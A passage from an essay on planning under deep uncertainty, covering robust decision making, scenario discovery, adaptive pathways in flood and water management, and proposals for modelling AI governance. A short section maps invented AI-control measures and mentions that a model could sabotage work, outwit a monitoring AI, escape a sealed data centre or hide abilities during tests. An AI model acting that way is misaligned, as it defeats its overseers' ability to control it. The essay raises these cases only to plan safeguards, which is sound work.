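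|---|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | What planners can't control | How fast the danger doubles; how long the response takes | How fast new technology gets cheaper; how businesses choose it; how much harm warming does |
| L: levers | What planners can do | Set an earlier trigger; prepare in advance | Tax carbon; subsidise low-carbon technology |
| R: relationships | How X and L lead to results | Warning = doubling time × doublings left | Simulation of businesses choosing energy technology |
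| M: measures | How planners judge results | Whether the response arrives in time | Economic performance and emissions |

Next, analysts run a plan through many futures. Suppose the doubling time could be any whole number of months from one to ten, and the lead time could be anything from 3 to 30 months in steps of three. That makes 100 futures. With the trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level, three doublings remain, so the plan fails whenever the lead time is more than three times the doubling time. This happens in 45 of the 100 futures. (That isn't a 45 percent chance of failure, because nobody has claimed that the 100 futures are equally likely.)

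A realistic model has too many inputs for analysts to test every combination of values. Testing ten values for each of 30 inputs would require 10³⁰ runs, so analysts test a much smaller sample of combinations, spread across the whole range of every input.

The third step is scenario discovery, in which a program looks for a short description of the futures where the plan fails. The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains every future and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures. Analysts judge the resulting boxes by coverage, the share of all failures that the box contains, and density, the share of futures inside the box that are failures.

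| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 45 | 100% | 45% |
| Doubling time up to 7 months, lead time at least 12 | 49 | 39 | 87% | 80% |
| Doubling time up to 5 months, lead time at least 15 | 30 | 29 | 64% | 97% |

Coverage usually falls as density rises. The smallest box contains almost only failures, but it leaves out more than a third of all failures. Planners who want to know when to worry might prefer the middle box, while those who need a convincing example of failure might prefer the smallest. Planners also need a description that people can remember, so a box with two conditions is more useful in a meeting than one with nine.

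The planners could then revise the plan by setting the trigger at 1/64 of the dangerous level, which leaves six doublings before that level, or by doing 12 months of the response's work in advance. The earlier trigger alone cuts the failures from 45 to 20, and advance preparation alone cuts them to 15. Doing both leaves six failures, all with a doubling time of one or two months and a lead time of at least 21 months.

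Finally, the planners compare trade-offs. The earlier trigger will produce more false alarms, and the preparation costs money even if the danger never grows. If neither measure seems worth its drawbacks, or if the six remaining failures are too serious to accept, the planners return to the list of levers and look for another option.

### A water plan in 200 futures

RAND applied the same steps to a real plan from the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, the Californian water supplier with the five-yearly checks. In 2005 the agency planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent, without considering climate change. RAND simulated this plan to 2030 in 200 cases that differed in climate, water use, the price of imported water and the agency's success in carrying out its plan. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost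 of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the best estimate. Lempert and colleagues report that it failed in 120 cases.

Most of those failures occurred when three of the six uncertain inputs changed together. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10 percent and the amount of rain reaching the aquifers by at least 3 percent, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. Someone who varied one input at a time could easily have missed this combination, because no single change was enough to make the plan fail.

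RAND then tested improvements. Adding the five-yearly checks to the same first actions cut the high-cost cases from 120 to about 30. The agency also chose to add more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which brought the number down to 25. An alternative with every available improvement and no checks would have removed almost all the high-cost cases, but it was harder to carry out.

Most of the gain came from the checks, which is good evidence that an adaptive plan can beat a fixed one with the same first steps. But in the simulation, the agency always made its checks and acted on them. A real agency might delay because a correction is expensive or unpopular, and then the adaptive plan would do worse than the 30 cases suggest.

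### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

The carbon study shows how the method can be used when people disagree about how the economy works. In *Carrots and Sticks for New Technology* (2000), David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments that want to reduce greenhouse gas emissions should subsidise new low-carbon technology as well as tax carbon. The standard economic advice is to rely on the tax, because it leaves businesses free to find the cheapest way to cut emissions. The case for this advice is weaker if early buyers of new technology benefit others without being paid for it, for example by helping to bring the price down or by showing that the technology works.

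Robalino and Lempert built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many decision-makers follow their own rules. The agents were businesses that chose among energy technologies with different emissions. The businesses were unsure how well a new technology would perform, and they could learn from their own experience or by asking others who had already bought it. They also wanted different things, so some would buy a new technology while it was still too expensive for the rest.

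The model had 30 uncertain inputs. Lempert, who uses the study as the handbook's worked example, describes a comparison of four strategies across 1,611 futures. The strategies were no new action, a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together. The tax and subsidy were adaptive. The tax would rise every year unless it became too great a burden on the economy, and the subsidy would end once the technology had caught on or clearly failed.

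Five of the 30 inputs largely determined which strategy did best. They included how much the businesses' preferences differed, how much cheaper the new technology became with use, how much businesses learned from one another, and how much damage climate change would do. The result shows which facts the two sides would have to agree on to settle their dispute, and which they can stop arguing about.

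The combined policy held up best because the tax and the subsidy each make up for a weakness in the other. A tax gives every business a reason to use less carbon, including those that will never buy the new technology, but it doesn't pay early buyers for the benefit they bring to others. A subsidy does, but it leaves the old technologies as cheap as before. If early buyers bring little benefit to others, the subsidy wastes some money and the tax alone does a little better, though the stopping rule limits the waste. Even a modest expectation that learning effects are large, or that climate change will be serious, is therefore a reason to add the subsidy as a hedge.

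The last step was a computer search for counter-examples. The sample of 1,611 futures is tiny compared with all the possible combinations of 30 inputs, so it could have missed a small region where the combined policy fails. A search program can look for such a region by changing the least favourable futures found so far to see whether they get worse. The combined policy remained the recommendation after this search, but the search could only find failures that the model could represent. If the manufacturers became politically powerful and the government kept paying the subsidy for that reason after the technology had failed, the policy would do worse than in any of the futures tested. The search could not have found this failure because the model did not include politics.

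### Laboratory tests of scenarios and forecasts

Even a good analysis helps little if the people who receive it can't use it. Lempert took part in three sets of experiments on whether they can, so the evidence comes partly from one of the method's developers.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and a great deal of uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many options. One version of the tool presented scenarios and the other presented forecasts. People with the scenario version chose robust strategies significantly more often, seemingly in large part because they paid more attention to worst-case futures.

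However, the two groups explored the options in much the same way. The project description, the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Subaward*, started from the idea that scenarios help people redesign a decision by adding new and adaptive options, which people also need to do in the later steps of robust decision making. The experiment supports the more limited claim that scenarios change which of the available options people choose.

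The shift towards robust strategies is an improvement only if people would otherwise have taken too much risk. *Aided and unaided decisions with imprecise probabilities in the domain of losses* (Budescu, Broomell and colleagues) gives some reason to doubt that they would. Participants faced possible losses that depended on drawing balls from an urn, and they knew only roughly what the urn contained. They preferred safe actions even when these were much more expensive, and this preference grew as the information got vaguer. If officials behave the same way, a tool that draws their attention to the worst case may strengthen that preference. In AI policy, that could lead them to accept almost any drawback in a plan that looks safe, without checking how much danger it removes.

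Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied the output of scenario discovery. In the invented warning example, failure occurs when the lead time is more than three times the doubling time, and the boxes in the table only approximate this condition. An analyst can describe it exactly by combining the two inputs into one, and Parker and colleagues tested a similar technique in two experiments. Users liked the gain in accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. Lead time and doubling time are both lengths of time, so users would probably accept combining them. A combination of doubling time and public trust in government might fit the failures better but have no meaning to users.

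They also interviewed experts about scenarios written by hand and scenarios derived from simulations. The experts found the written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping a problem. They thought the simulation-based scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options. An AI strategy group could reasonably use both, with written scenarios to decide what to include in the model and simulations to compare the plans.

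### Proposals to model AI governance

Max Reddel, a researcher in model-based policy analysis, proposed in 2023 that people working on AI governance adopt these methods. He would start with an agent-based model whose agents are AI developers, regulators, members of the public and perhaps AI systems. He prefers this to the economic models common in climate policy, which assume that markets stay in balance and that people foresee what is coming. Those assumptions might not hold in a fast takeoff, which could bring surprise and panic.

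In Reddel's plan, analysts first find a handful of very different futures in which things go badly. For each one, a search algorithm looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Analysts then test these policies in tens of thousands of other futures and let officials choose among those that still perform acceptably. Reddel wants to keep goals such as safety, equality and economic output separate rather than combine them into a single score, because the weights would hide disagreements about values.

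He sketched two applications, one on fairness in AI systems and one on existential risk, and called both very rough and preliminary. He also acknowledged that officials may find the output hard to absorb, and that a full search with a large agent-based model can take weeks, months or even years. If one policy on the menu is safer and another leaves people freer, the search shows how much safety officials would have to give up for the added freedom, but they still have to make the hardest choice, which of the two policies they want.

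A second, more practical proposal, published in 2026 on the same internet forum, calls for a shared, open-source model that AI policy groups could adapt to their own needs, perhaps with help from a consultancy. It illustrates the need with a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. China could block chip exports, block the supplies the factories need, or invade. The factories could be destroyed, defended or captured intact. These three actions and three outcomes already make nine combinations, not counting differences in US stockpiles or Dutch policy on exporting chipmaking machines. Eight more questions with two answers each would bring the total to 2,304, far too many to discuss in a workshop.

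The proposal also describes a risk that would arise if it were widely adopted. Policy groups that plan separately tend to make different mistakes, so some may be prepared for events that surprise others, but groups that all use versions of one model may all miss the same thing. Some signposts may also be useless in practice because governments keep the relevant information secret until it is too late to prepare.

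### Models of AI policy and AI races in 2025 and 2026

The second proposal's author knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance, but there was already a close example in economic policy. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) used robust decision making to compare 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how much tasks depend on one another.

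Sytsma distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over work that people do now, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already perform. Replacing a human translator would be horizontal, while making an existing translation program more accurate would be vertical. For every policy objective, the best-performing packages all included strong incentives for vertical automation. Whether governments should also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help. Many packages could achieve moderate growth, but fewer worked as the target rose towards transformative growth, even when Sytsma allowed inequality to grow faster.

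Officials can act on these findings without a forecast of AI progress. Sytsma suggests that they strongly encourage vertical automation and moderately restrain horizontal automation, particularly if they want to keep growth at its historical rate and limit inequality. To follow this advice, officials would need to tell the two apart in real firms, and Sytsma recommends research on how to measure the difference. Sytsma describes robustness as the probability of reaching a goal across the scenarios, so one could object that counting scenarios amounts to giving each one a weight. The study measures income and inequality, so a policy package could do well in it and still speed up the development of dangerous systems.

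RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* simulates the economy from 2025 to 2045 in a world that embraces AI agents and in one that limits AI to tools. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average and ends up nearly four times larger. But the simulations assume that people have solved AI safety and alignment, and whether they have is the main thing a government would want to know before choosing agents over tools. The two figures also don't fit a steady difference in growth, since an extra 3.8 points a year would make the economy with agents only about twice as large after 20 years. A minority of runs with very fast growth may be pulling up the average, in which case a planner would learn more from seeing which conditions produce those runs than from the average itself.

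Other recent studies use a few scenarios rather than searching a large space of them. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, combines faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital in a set of long-term scenarios. It then considers what each would mean for American federal debt and policy. Its authors are interested in policies that hold up across the set, which is also the aim of robust decision making. But with only a few scenarios, someone has to choose the combinations in advance and may leave out a dangerous one, like the water agency's three conditions.

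*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) goes further towards exploration by simulating six versions of a race between technologies that help states hide a nuclear weapons programme and technologies that help others detect one. In the version with transformative AI, the ten-year probability of proliferation is 33 percent, and a "moonshot" investment in detection lowers it only to 32. Adding opportunistic behaviour to this scenario raises the probability to 76 percent, and the same investment lowers it to 59. The investment therefore looks far more valuable in the second case than in the first, where it has almost no effect. Readers can change the assumptions themselves in a browser-based version of the model. For robust decision making, an analyst would also vary many assumptions at once and use a program to find the conditions under which each policy fails.

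Most models of the AI race itself come from game theory. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models several versions of the race as games to find each player's most likely actions and payoffs and to identify possible routes to cooperation. This approach can show why a rival would reject an agreement, which a simulation with fixed behaviour would miss. But the results depend on the payoffs, and players in a real race may not know one another's payoffs or even their own.

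Anyone who used language models to play the governments and companies in Reddel's agent-based model would have to treat the choice of language model and the wording of its instructions as further uncertainties. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in simplified AI development races and found that they differed in how they reacted to risk, to opponents and to being ahead or behind. Some models could recall the rules without keeping track of the state of the game, and presenting the same game in a different but equivalent way could change how they played.

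No published study seems to test policies for the AI race, or for preventing loss of control, across thousands of simulated futures and then use scenario discovery to find where they fail. Gan's takeoff model would be a natural place to start. An analyst could vary the productivity of safety research, the length of takeoff and the rival's delay together, and look for the combinations in which an early pause does more harm than good.

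### Are the futures only the modeller's imagination?

The obvious objection is that such a study would explore little more than its maker's ideas. The water agency had rainfall records and a good understanding of how water reaches an aquifer, but nobody has observed AI systems fully taking over AI research and then improving themselves, so a model of takeoff has to rely mostly on judgement. If the modeller never considers that AI systems might hide their abilities during tests, even a million runs won't include that possibility. A large number of runs can also mislead readers, because a policy that "succeeded in 95 percent of 10,000 futures" sounds much better tested than it is.

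Lempert and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to predict. They treat models as "mapping assumptions to consequences" rather than as representations accurate enough to recommend an action, so they think a model can be useful before anyone knows which assumptions are true. In the terrorism insurance dispute, this mapping reduced 17 uncertainties to two that legislators could discuss.

The reply is convincing when people accept the map, as they could in the insurance case, where much of the model was arithmetic about who pays for which losses. For AI, people dispute the map too. Tadepalli and Lifland's group, for example, disagree about whether automated researchers would have to wait for data from other fields. Changing the inputs cannot reconcile a model that leaves out such data with one that requires them.

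Analysts can respond by running models with different equations as well as different inputs. The invented warning example assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of time. The table compares that assumption with the accelerating growth from the last section, in which each doubling takes a third less time than the one before.

| Plan | Failures in 100 futures, steady growth | Failures in 100 futures, accelerating growth |
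|---|---|---|
| Trigger at 1/8 | 45 | 66 |
| Trigger at 1/64 | 20 | 55 |
| Trigger at 1/8, with 12 months' work done in advance | 15 | 27 |
| Trigger at 1/64, with 12 months' work done in advance | 6 | 21 |

The number of failures depends heavily on the equation, so neither column is a reliable guide to how safe a plan is, but the order of the plans is the same in both. Advance preparation beats an earlier trigger, and by far more when growth accelerates, because the extra doublings then add little time. Planners who disagree about the shape of growth could still agree to prepare first. A third model might reverse the order, for example if the advance work did not fit the danger that arrived. The critics would then have a specific claim to dispute, and the planners could add it to the model.

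Exploratory models are better for finding weaknesses in plans than for showing that plans are robust. An analyst can reveal a serious weakness with a single future that people find believable, but showing robustness requires a set of futures with no important omissions, which nobody can guarantee for advanced AI. A government could reasonably drop a treaty proposal because it fails whenever takeoff lasts less than a year, but it would have much less reason to adopt a rival proposal just because it succeeded in every run.

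Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that officials use AI forecasts to structure a range of scenarios, rather than optimise around point estimates. They also suggest observable triggers for dropping assumptions of long timelines, such as AI systems that can complete software projects that take several weeks on their own, or automation of more than half of AI research. Planners can use these triggers without agreeing on when they will occur.

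Some decisions don't require a model of AI development. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making for choosing what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis. It notes that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency has already matched disaster scenarios to a national list of capabilities. A similar list for AI would contain far more capabilities than any government could afford, so the paper proposes two tests: whether a capability is valuable in many futures, and whether it protects cheaply against the worst ones. To compare a trained inspection team with a legal power to shut down data centres, officials would need only a varied set of crises and a rough judgement of how much each measure would help in each.

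## Adaptive pathways in flood and water planning

Once planners know the conditions under which a plan fails, they have to decide what to do when those conditions arise, and in what order. The order matters because some measures rule out others and a flood barrier can take decades to build. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, or adaptive pathways for short, is a method that helps planners make these decisions. They have used it on rivers and coasts for more than ten years, so there is some evidence of how it works outside computer simulations.

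### From tipping points to a map

In 2006, Dutch researchers published new national climate scenarios, and officials had to update every strategic plan based on the old ones. The government wanted plans that depended less on any one set of scenarios. Researchers therefore worked out how much change a policy could take before it stopped meeting its target, and only then estimated when that would happen. They called this limit the policy's "adaptation tipping point". A dike high enough for at most one metre of sea-level rise has a tipping point of one metre. When a new climate scenario comes out, planners only have to update the date when they expect to reach that point.

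The method also builds on dynamic adaptive planning, which Warren Walker and colleagues described in 2001. Planners draft a basic plan, look for ways it could fail or do unexpectedly well, and prepare actions for each. The website Uncertain Futures lists five types of action. Mitigating actions reduce likely harms, and hedging actions reduce uncertain ones, as the reserved tent does in the wedding example. Seizing actions take advantage of likely opportunities, and exploiting actions do the same for uncertain ones. Shaping actions try to change outside events. Planners then choose signposts and triggers. Dynamic adaptive planning protects one basic plan, whereas adaptive pathways also cover what could replace each measure once it is no longer enough.

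The full method has seven steps:

1. Define success through indicators and targets, and list the main uncertainties.
2. Find the tipping points of the current policy, and use scenarios to estimate when they will arrive.
3. List further measures and find the tipping point of each.
4. Draw the possible sequences of measures as a map, and compare their costs, side effects and flexibility.
5. Choose the first actions, the options to keep open, and the signposts and triggers.
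6. Carry out the first actions, along with any preparations that keep later options open.
7. Monitor the signposts, and switch measures or reassess the plan when one reaches its trigger.

The map looks like an underground railway map. Each line is a measure, and the interchanges are points where planners can switch to another measure. The lines run through time, so planners can't travel back along them.

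### The Waas River

The researchers demonstrate the method on the Waas, a fictitious river with realistic data. Over the past 25 years, dry spells made the river too shallow for cargo boats on an average of 29 days a year. The planners want to reduce this to less than 2 percent of the year, or about seven days, and they count a measure as having failed if it misses the target four years in a row.

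The three climate scenarios are no change, moderate change with slightly wetter summers, and stronger change with much drier summers. Combining each scenario with ten simulated centuries of weather gives 30 futures.

| Measure | How long it meets the target |
|---|---|
| Current policy | Fails almost immediately |
| Medium-sized ships | About a year longer than the current policy |
| Small-scale dredging | Until late in the century, but less long with strong climate change |
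| Small-scale dredging and medium-sized ships | To the end of the century, even with strong climate change |
| Small ships | The whole century in all 30 futures |
| Large-scale dredging | The whole century in all 30 futures |

The preferred plan starts with small-scale dredging, which may eventually fail, even though small ships and large-scale dredging are both very robust. Small-scale dredging is relatively cheap and puts off the larger investments for decades. Planners can later switch to large-scale dredging or small ships, or add medium-sized ships. Choosing small ships or large-scale dredging now would leave them less room to change course. With large-scale dredging, they might also pay for far more dredging than the river needs yet.

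Some preparations keep the later options open. The planners can find places to put the dredged soil. If low water becomes more common, they can require shipping companies to replace ageing vessels with smaller ones, which costs less than scrapping good ships.

The number of days when boats can't sail may be a poor signpost, though it is the obvious one, because extreme conditions are rare and vary so much from year to year that a trend could take a long time to show up. The method's developers found that indicators with no direct link to the target can give earlier and more reliable signals.

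### London's movable deadlines

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is one of the best-known real examples of adaptive pathways. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it with its partners in 2012. Upstream of the Thames Barrier, river walls hold back ordinary high tides, and the agency closes the barrier against higher ones. As the sea rises, it must close the barrier more often or raise the walls. It wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year to leave time for maintenance.

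The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, checks progress every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reported that the sea at Southend, near the river's mouth, had risen by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. It still found no statistically significant increase in barrier closures. The yearly number had gone above ten only three times, but in one of those years it reached 50. A planner who looked only at closures could easily have mistaken one stormy winter for a trend, or missed a real trend among the quiet years.

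The Environment Agency changed its deadlines because of a projection. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates future closures from sea-level rise, tidal cycles, storm surges and forecasting errors. Using the model's results and newer climate data, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that it also moved the deadline for choosing a long-term replacement or upgrade for the barrier from 2050 to 2040, to allow enough time for planning and approval. The agency published these changes in April 2023, eleven years after the original plan and about two years after the monitoring report.

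This is good evidence that scheduled reviews can change a long-term plan before anything goes wrong. It is weaker evidence for adaptive pathways in particular, because an agency with a conventional plan could also have updated its forecast and moved its dates, and we can't observe what London would have done under such a plan.

The agency also adapted less than the word "pathways" suggests, and its approach is close to end-state planning with a flexible timetable. It has already decided how high the defences must be at each stage, and a change in the projections affects only the dates. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the same end point, a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120, whichever option the agency chooses first.

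What to do with the barrier before then is less settled. In 2012 the agency favoured two options. Its review found that costs and benefits had moved closer together, so it kept all seven options open, and four of them now look about equally good. To keep them open, the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it picks one, in an area where land is in great demand.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of in 2070. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), officials told ministers that the agency was using the gates more often than it had expected. IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives a cost of at least £20 billion. The current plan allows 30 years between choosing an option in 2040 and operating it in 2070. If the earlier replacement also takes 30 years,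 the agency would need to choose an option between 2020 and 2030, and 2020 has already passed. The agency might be able to work faster, but planners can have too little time even when a danger develops slowly and they monitor it closely.

The review also found that the agency's partners thought roles and responsibilities needed to be clearer, which matters because the agency maintains only 12 percent of the fixed defences, or 39 percent by length. The share of defences in the required condition had fallen from 98.6 to 97.5 percent in about five years, just below the 98 percent target. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the plan to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50 percent more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and partly because defences are deteriorating faster than expected.

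### The Netherlands, New Zealand and the Colorado River

The Dutch government's Delta Programme, which handles flood protection and freshwater supply, introduced a version of the method in 2011. *Keeping track of adaptation in the Dutch delta* (2016), by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, recommended setting up a group to look out for relevant developments outside the programme. The resulting Signal Group has published advice since 2018. According to the Delta Programme's *Signal Group*, an external evaluation led the group to add members from national institutes for social research and public health, so that it could follow social and economic signals as well as physical ones.

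Dutch researchers have proposed five tests for a signpost. It must be measurable and reliable, come early enough, convince decision-makers, and be connected to an institution that can act on it. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) uses the Delta Programme to study the related question of who should monitor what, when and for whom.

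*Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* (Maven's Notebook) reports a talk by Marjolijn Haasnoot, who developed adaptive pathways. She said the Dutch assess the signals every year and reassess the whole plan every six years. The most worrying possibility is that Antarctica loses ice quickly and the sea rises much faster than expected. The Dutch government has been exploring four responses, which are to build much larger river levees, close the rivers off from the sea and pump the river water out, create a new coastline further out, or give some land back to the water and relocate people.

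So far, this work has only prepared for a change of course. According to the Delta Programme's *The approach*, officials in 2025 were still working out which decisions they had to take immediately and which could wait. The programme's published maps mostly show one preferred path. Haasnoot considers this a bit of a challenge, since planners might need other paths if the future turns out differently. Ten years after the method was introduced, de Jong, de Vries and Timmermans (2021) wrote in *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* that "little is known" about how it functions.

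New Zealand's experience is mainly evidence that officials can learn the method. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and colleagues (2019) describe regional flood managers who asked for help with uncertainty. Researchers introduced the method through a game, and the managers then made a plan to cope with changing floods for at least 100 years under three climate scenarios. They also tested how much the choice of policy depended on the date of the next review and the weight they gave future costs.

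The method later entered national guidance on coastal adaptation. Deep South Challenge's *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021) explains how to set triggers. Planners first agree with the people affected on the threshold they want to avoid, then look for affordable indicators that will give them enough warning to act. The method took more than a decade to gain this much support, and there has been little time to test a century-long plan.

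The Colorado River supplies seven American states. A 2012 study by those states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation used robust decision making to look for ways to make the region less vulnerable to shortages. The river's best-known trigger comes from rules set in 2007, under which the government reduces deliveries when it expects Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, to start the year at or below 1,075 feet. In August 2021 the government declared a shortage for the first time and cut the next year's deliveries.

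The signal therefore changed a decision within months, but the planned cuts were much too small. In June 2022, the bureau said that users had to save another two to four million acre-feet, several times the cuts already in force. Neither the trigger nor the weak response can be attributed to the 2012 study, but the case shows that planners can choose a workable trigger and still plan too small a response.

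### What counts as success

In *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues say that governments have "successfully employed" methods for planning under deep uncertainty, and give the Colorado River, New Zealand and the Netherlands as examples. Officials in these places succeeded in using the methods to make plans, but nobody has shown that the plans led to fewer floods or shortages than ordinary planning would have. Several of the paper's authors helped to develop or spread the methods.

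Haasnoot and her colleagues reviewed about 230 case studies of adaptive pathways and classified around 40 percent as real-world work that informed policy. This is decent evidence that planners find the method usable, but again it doesn't show whether they make good decisions with it.

There is better evidence that drawing the map is useful. In the Philippine city of Cebu, planners found that they would need many of the available new water sources by 2040 even with little climate change, and possibly all of them before the end of this decade if climate change was severe. This showed them that their list of options was too short. An Australian water utility expected its main problem to be a growing volume of sewage sludge, but the first discussions showed that a ban on spreading sludge on land would be worse. In both cases, the planners benefited before anyone began monitoring signposts. Maven's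 Notebook takes both examples from Andrew Warren, who worked on such projects with Haasnoot, so they aren't independent evaluations.

### How far AI differs from water

The method's developers recommend it when planners can decide in stages, trends give usable signals, and there is time to carry out the next measure before conditions change too much. The sea at Southend rose by about ten centimetres between 1990 and 2018. A danger that doubles every few months is much harder to respond to, as the earlier warning-time calculation shows.

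Flood planners also have more authority than AI planners. London's flood defences have many owners, but under an 1879 law the Environment Agency can repair a neglected defence in much of the city and bill its owner. No government has similar power over a rival's data centres. Rivals also respond to one another's plans, whereas London's decisions don't change how fast the sea rises.

Water targets also involve value judgements. The Thames plan allows flood risk to grow in some marshes because better defences there would protect very few properties. But once people have agreed on such a target, they can measure the water in centimetres, whereas in AI they still disagree about what to measure.

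Suppose an AI company wants to be able to detect and stop any attempt by its own systems to sabotage its work. The table is a simple pathway map with invented numbers. In the fast future, everything happens three times as quickly as in the slow one, but the lead times stay the same.

| Current measure | Tipping point | When it arrives, slow / fast | Next measure and its lead time | Latest start, slow / fast |
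|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check all important AI work | There is too much work for them to check | Month 12 / month 4 | An older, trusted AI checks first: 6 months | Month 6 / 2 months ago |
| An older, trusted AI checks first | It misses more than one in 100 planted acts of sabotage | Month 30 / month 10 | The new AI works in a sealed-off data centre: 18 months | Month 12 / 8 months ago |
| The new AI works in a sealed-off data centre | It gets out during a test | Month 60 / month 20 | Countries halt the development of stronger AI: 36 months | Month 24 / 16 months ago |

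In the slow future, this works much like the Waas plan. The company can begin with human checks and wait six months before preparing anything else. In the fast future, even if it starts all three preparations today, they will be ready 2, 8 and 16 months after their tipping points, and the company will have to slow down or stop during those gaps. It can still use the map to decide what to prepare, but it has to start now on most of the options it would have kept for later.

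The rows may also be in the wrong order. The sea won't rise a metre overnight, but a new model could outwit the older AI and escape from the sealed-off data centre in the same month. Unlike a tide gauge, which works the same way on every tide, tests may mislead planners if the AI recognises them.

The company also can't carry out the last measure alone. Several AI companies have published capability thresholds that work as triggers, but a company's own threshold doesn't bind its competitors. An earlier step could make the halt less likely. If the sealed-off data centre belongs to a secret national project, other countries may conclude that they are in a race and refuse to negotiate. A planner who considered only the next measure would probably miss this, so the map is worth drawing even if its dates are unreliable.

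People also disagree about which end state to aim for with AI. Londoners may argue about where to put a barrier, but hardly anyone wants the city to flood. Someone who believes their country must build the strongest AI first will see the halt as a mistake and want a different end state in the last row. A shared map would therefore need branches towards different end states, and the parties would have to find first steps that keep open the branches they care about.

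The sketch has only one route, whereas planners on the Waas who start with small-scale dredging have three ways to continue. If the international halt proves impossible, the company has nothing left to switch to. Like the planners in Cebu, it therefore needs to look for more options long before it reaches the last tipping point.

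## Company studies of planned and emergent strategy

An adaptive pathway is still a plan, because planners work out the possible sequences of measures before they start. Some organisations, however, end up with a strategy that nobody planned. Management scholars have argued since the 1970s about how often this happens and whether managers should rely on it.

### What organisations plan and what they do

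*Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) distinguishes an organisation's intended strategy, which is its plan, from its realised strategy, which is the pattern in what it actually does. The part of the plan it carries out is its deliberate strategy, and the part it abandons is unrealised. An emergent strategy is a consistent pattern that nobody planned. Suppose a bakery plans to open five cafés but opens two and gives up on the rest. The two cafés are deliberate strategy, and the other three are unrealised. If restaurants meanwhile keep asking to buy its bread, and the owner agrees each time until most of the bakery's income comes from them, the restaurant trade is an emergent strategy.

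Real strategies usually mix deliberate and emergent elements. A strategy would be perfectly deliberate only if its leaders had precise intentions, everyone in the organisation shared them, and nothing outside could interfere. A perfectly emergent strategy would require consistent action without any intention behind it.

Mintzberg and several co-workers reconstructed the histories of organisations that included Volkswagen and Air Canada. They listed each organisation's decisions in order, looked for periods in which the decisions were consistent, and then used documents and interviews to find out whether anyone had intended the pattern. Mintzberg says in *Tracking Strategies* that the histories usually covered three or four decades, and that one covered a century and a half. At the National Film Board of Canada, one of the organisations studied, managers in the 1950s were still debating whether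 to make films for television when one film-maker made a series. Colleagues followed, and within months the board was committed to television.

Researchers using this method can find patterns that arose by chance. If an organisation made ten yes-or-no decisions by tossing a coin, the chance of at least four identical decisions in a row would be 46 percent. Interviews and documents reduce this risk, but people asked about a run of similar decisions may invent a reason for it.

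Mintzberg and Waters arranged the strategies they found into eight types, running roughly from the most deliberate to the most emergent.

| Type | Where the pattern comes from |
|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders set precise aims and use budgets and controls to achieve them |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader follows a personal vision and can change it at will |
| Ideological | Members share a vision and hold one another to it |
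| Umbrella | Leaders set bounds or broad targets, and others decide how to act within them |
| Process | Leaders control hiring, structure and procedures, and others decide what to do |
| Unconnected | One part of the organisation goes its own way |
| Consensus | People adjust to one another until they are all doing much the same thing |
| Imposed | An outside force, such as a government or a dominant customer, leaves no real choice |

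The umbrella strategy is the most useful of these for the dispute about end states. Leaders deliberately set bounds, and the strategy inside them emerges. A company's leaders might, for example, insist that every product be aimed at the expensive end of the market but let the designers decide what the products are. This approach suits leaders who know roughly where they want to go but can't foresee the route. Commander's intent is a similar military idea.

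Someone will eventually act outside the bounds. The leaders can then stop them, wait and see, or move the bounds. Moving the bounds may be sensible if the unauthorised work turns out well, but leaders who move them every time don't have an umbrella strategy. Outsiders can check for this by asking for an example of something the organisation wanted to do but gave up because it fell outside the bounds.

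### Two histories of Honda

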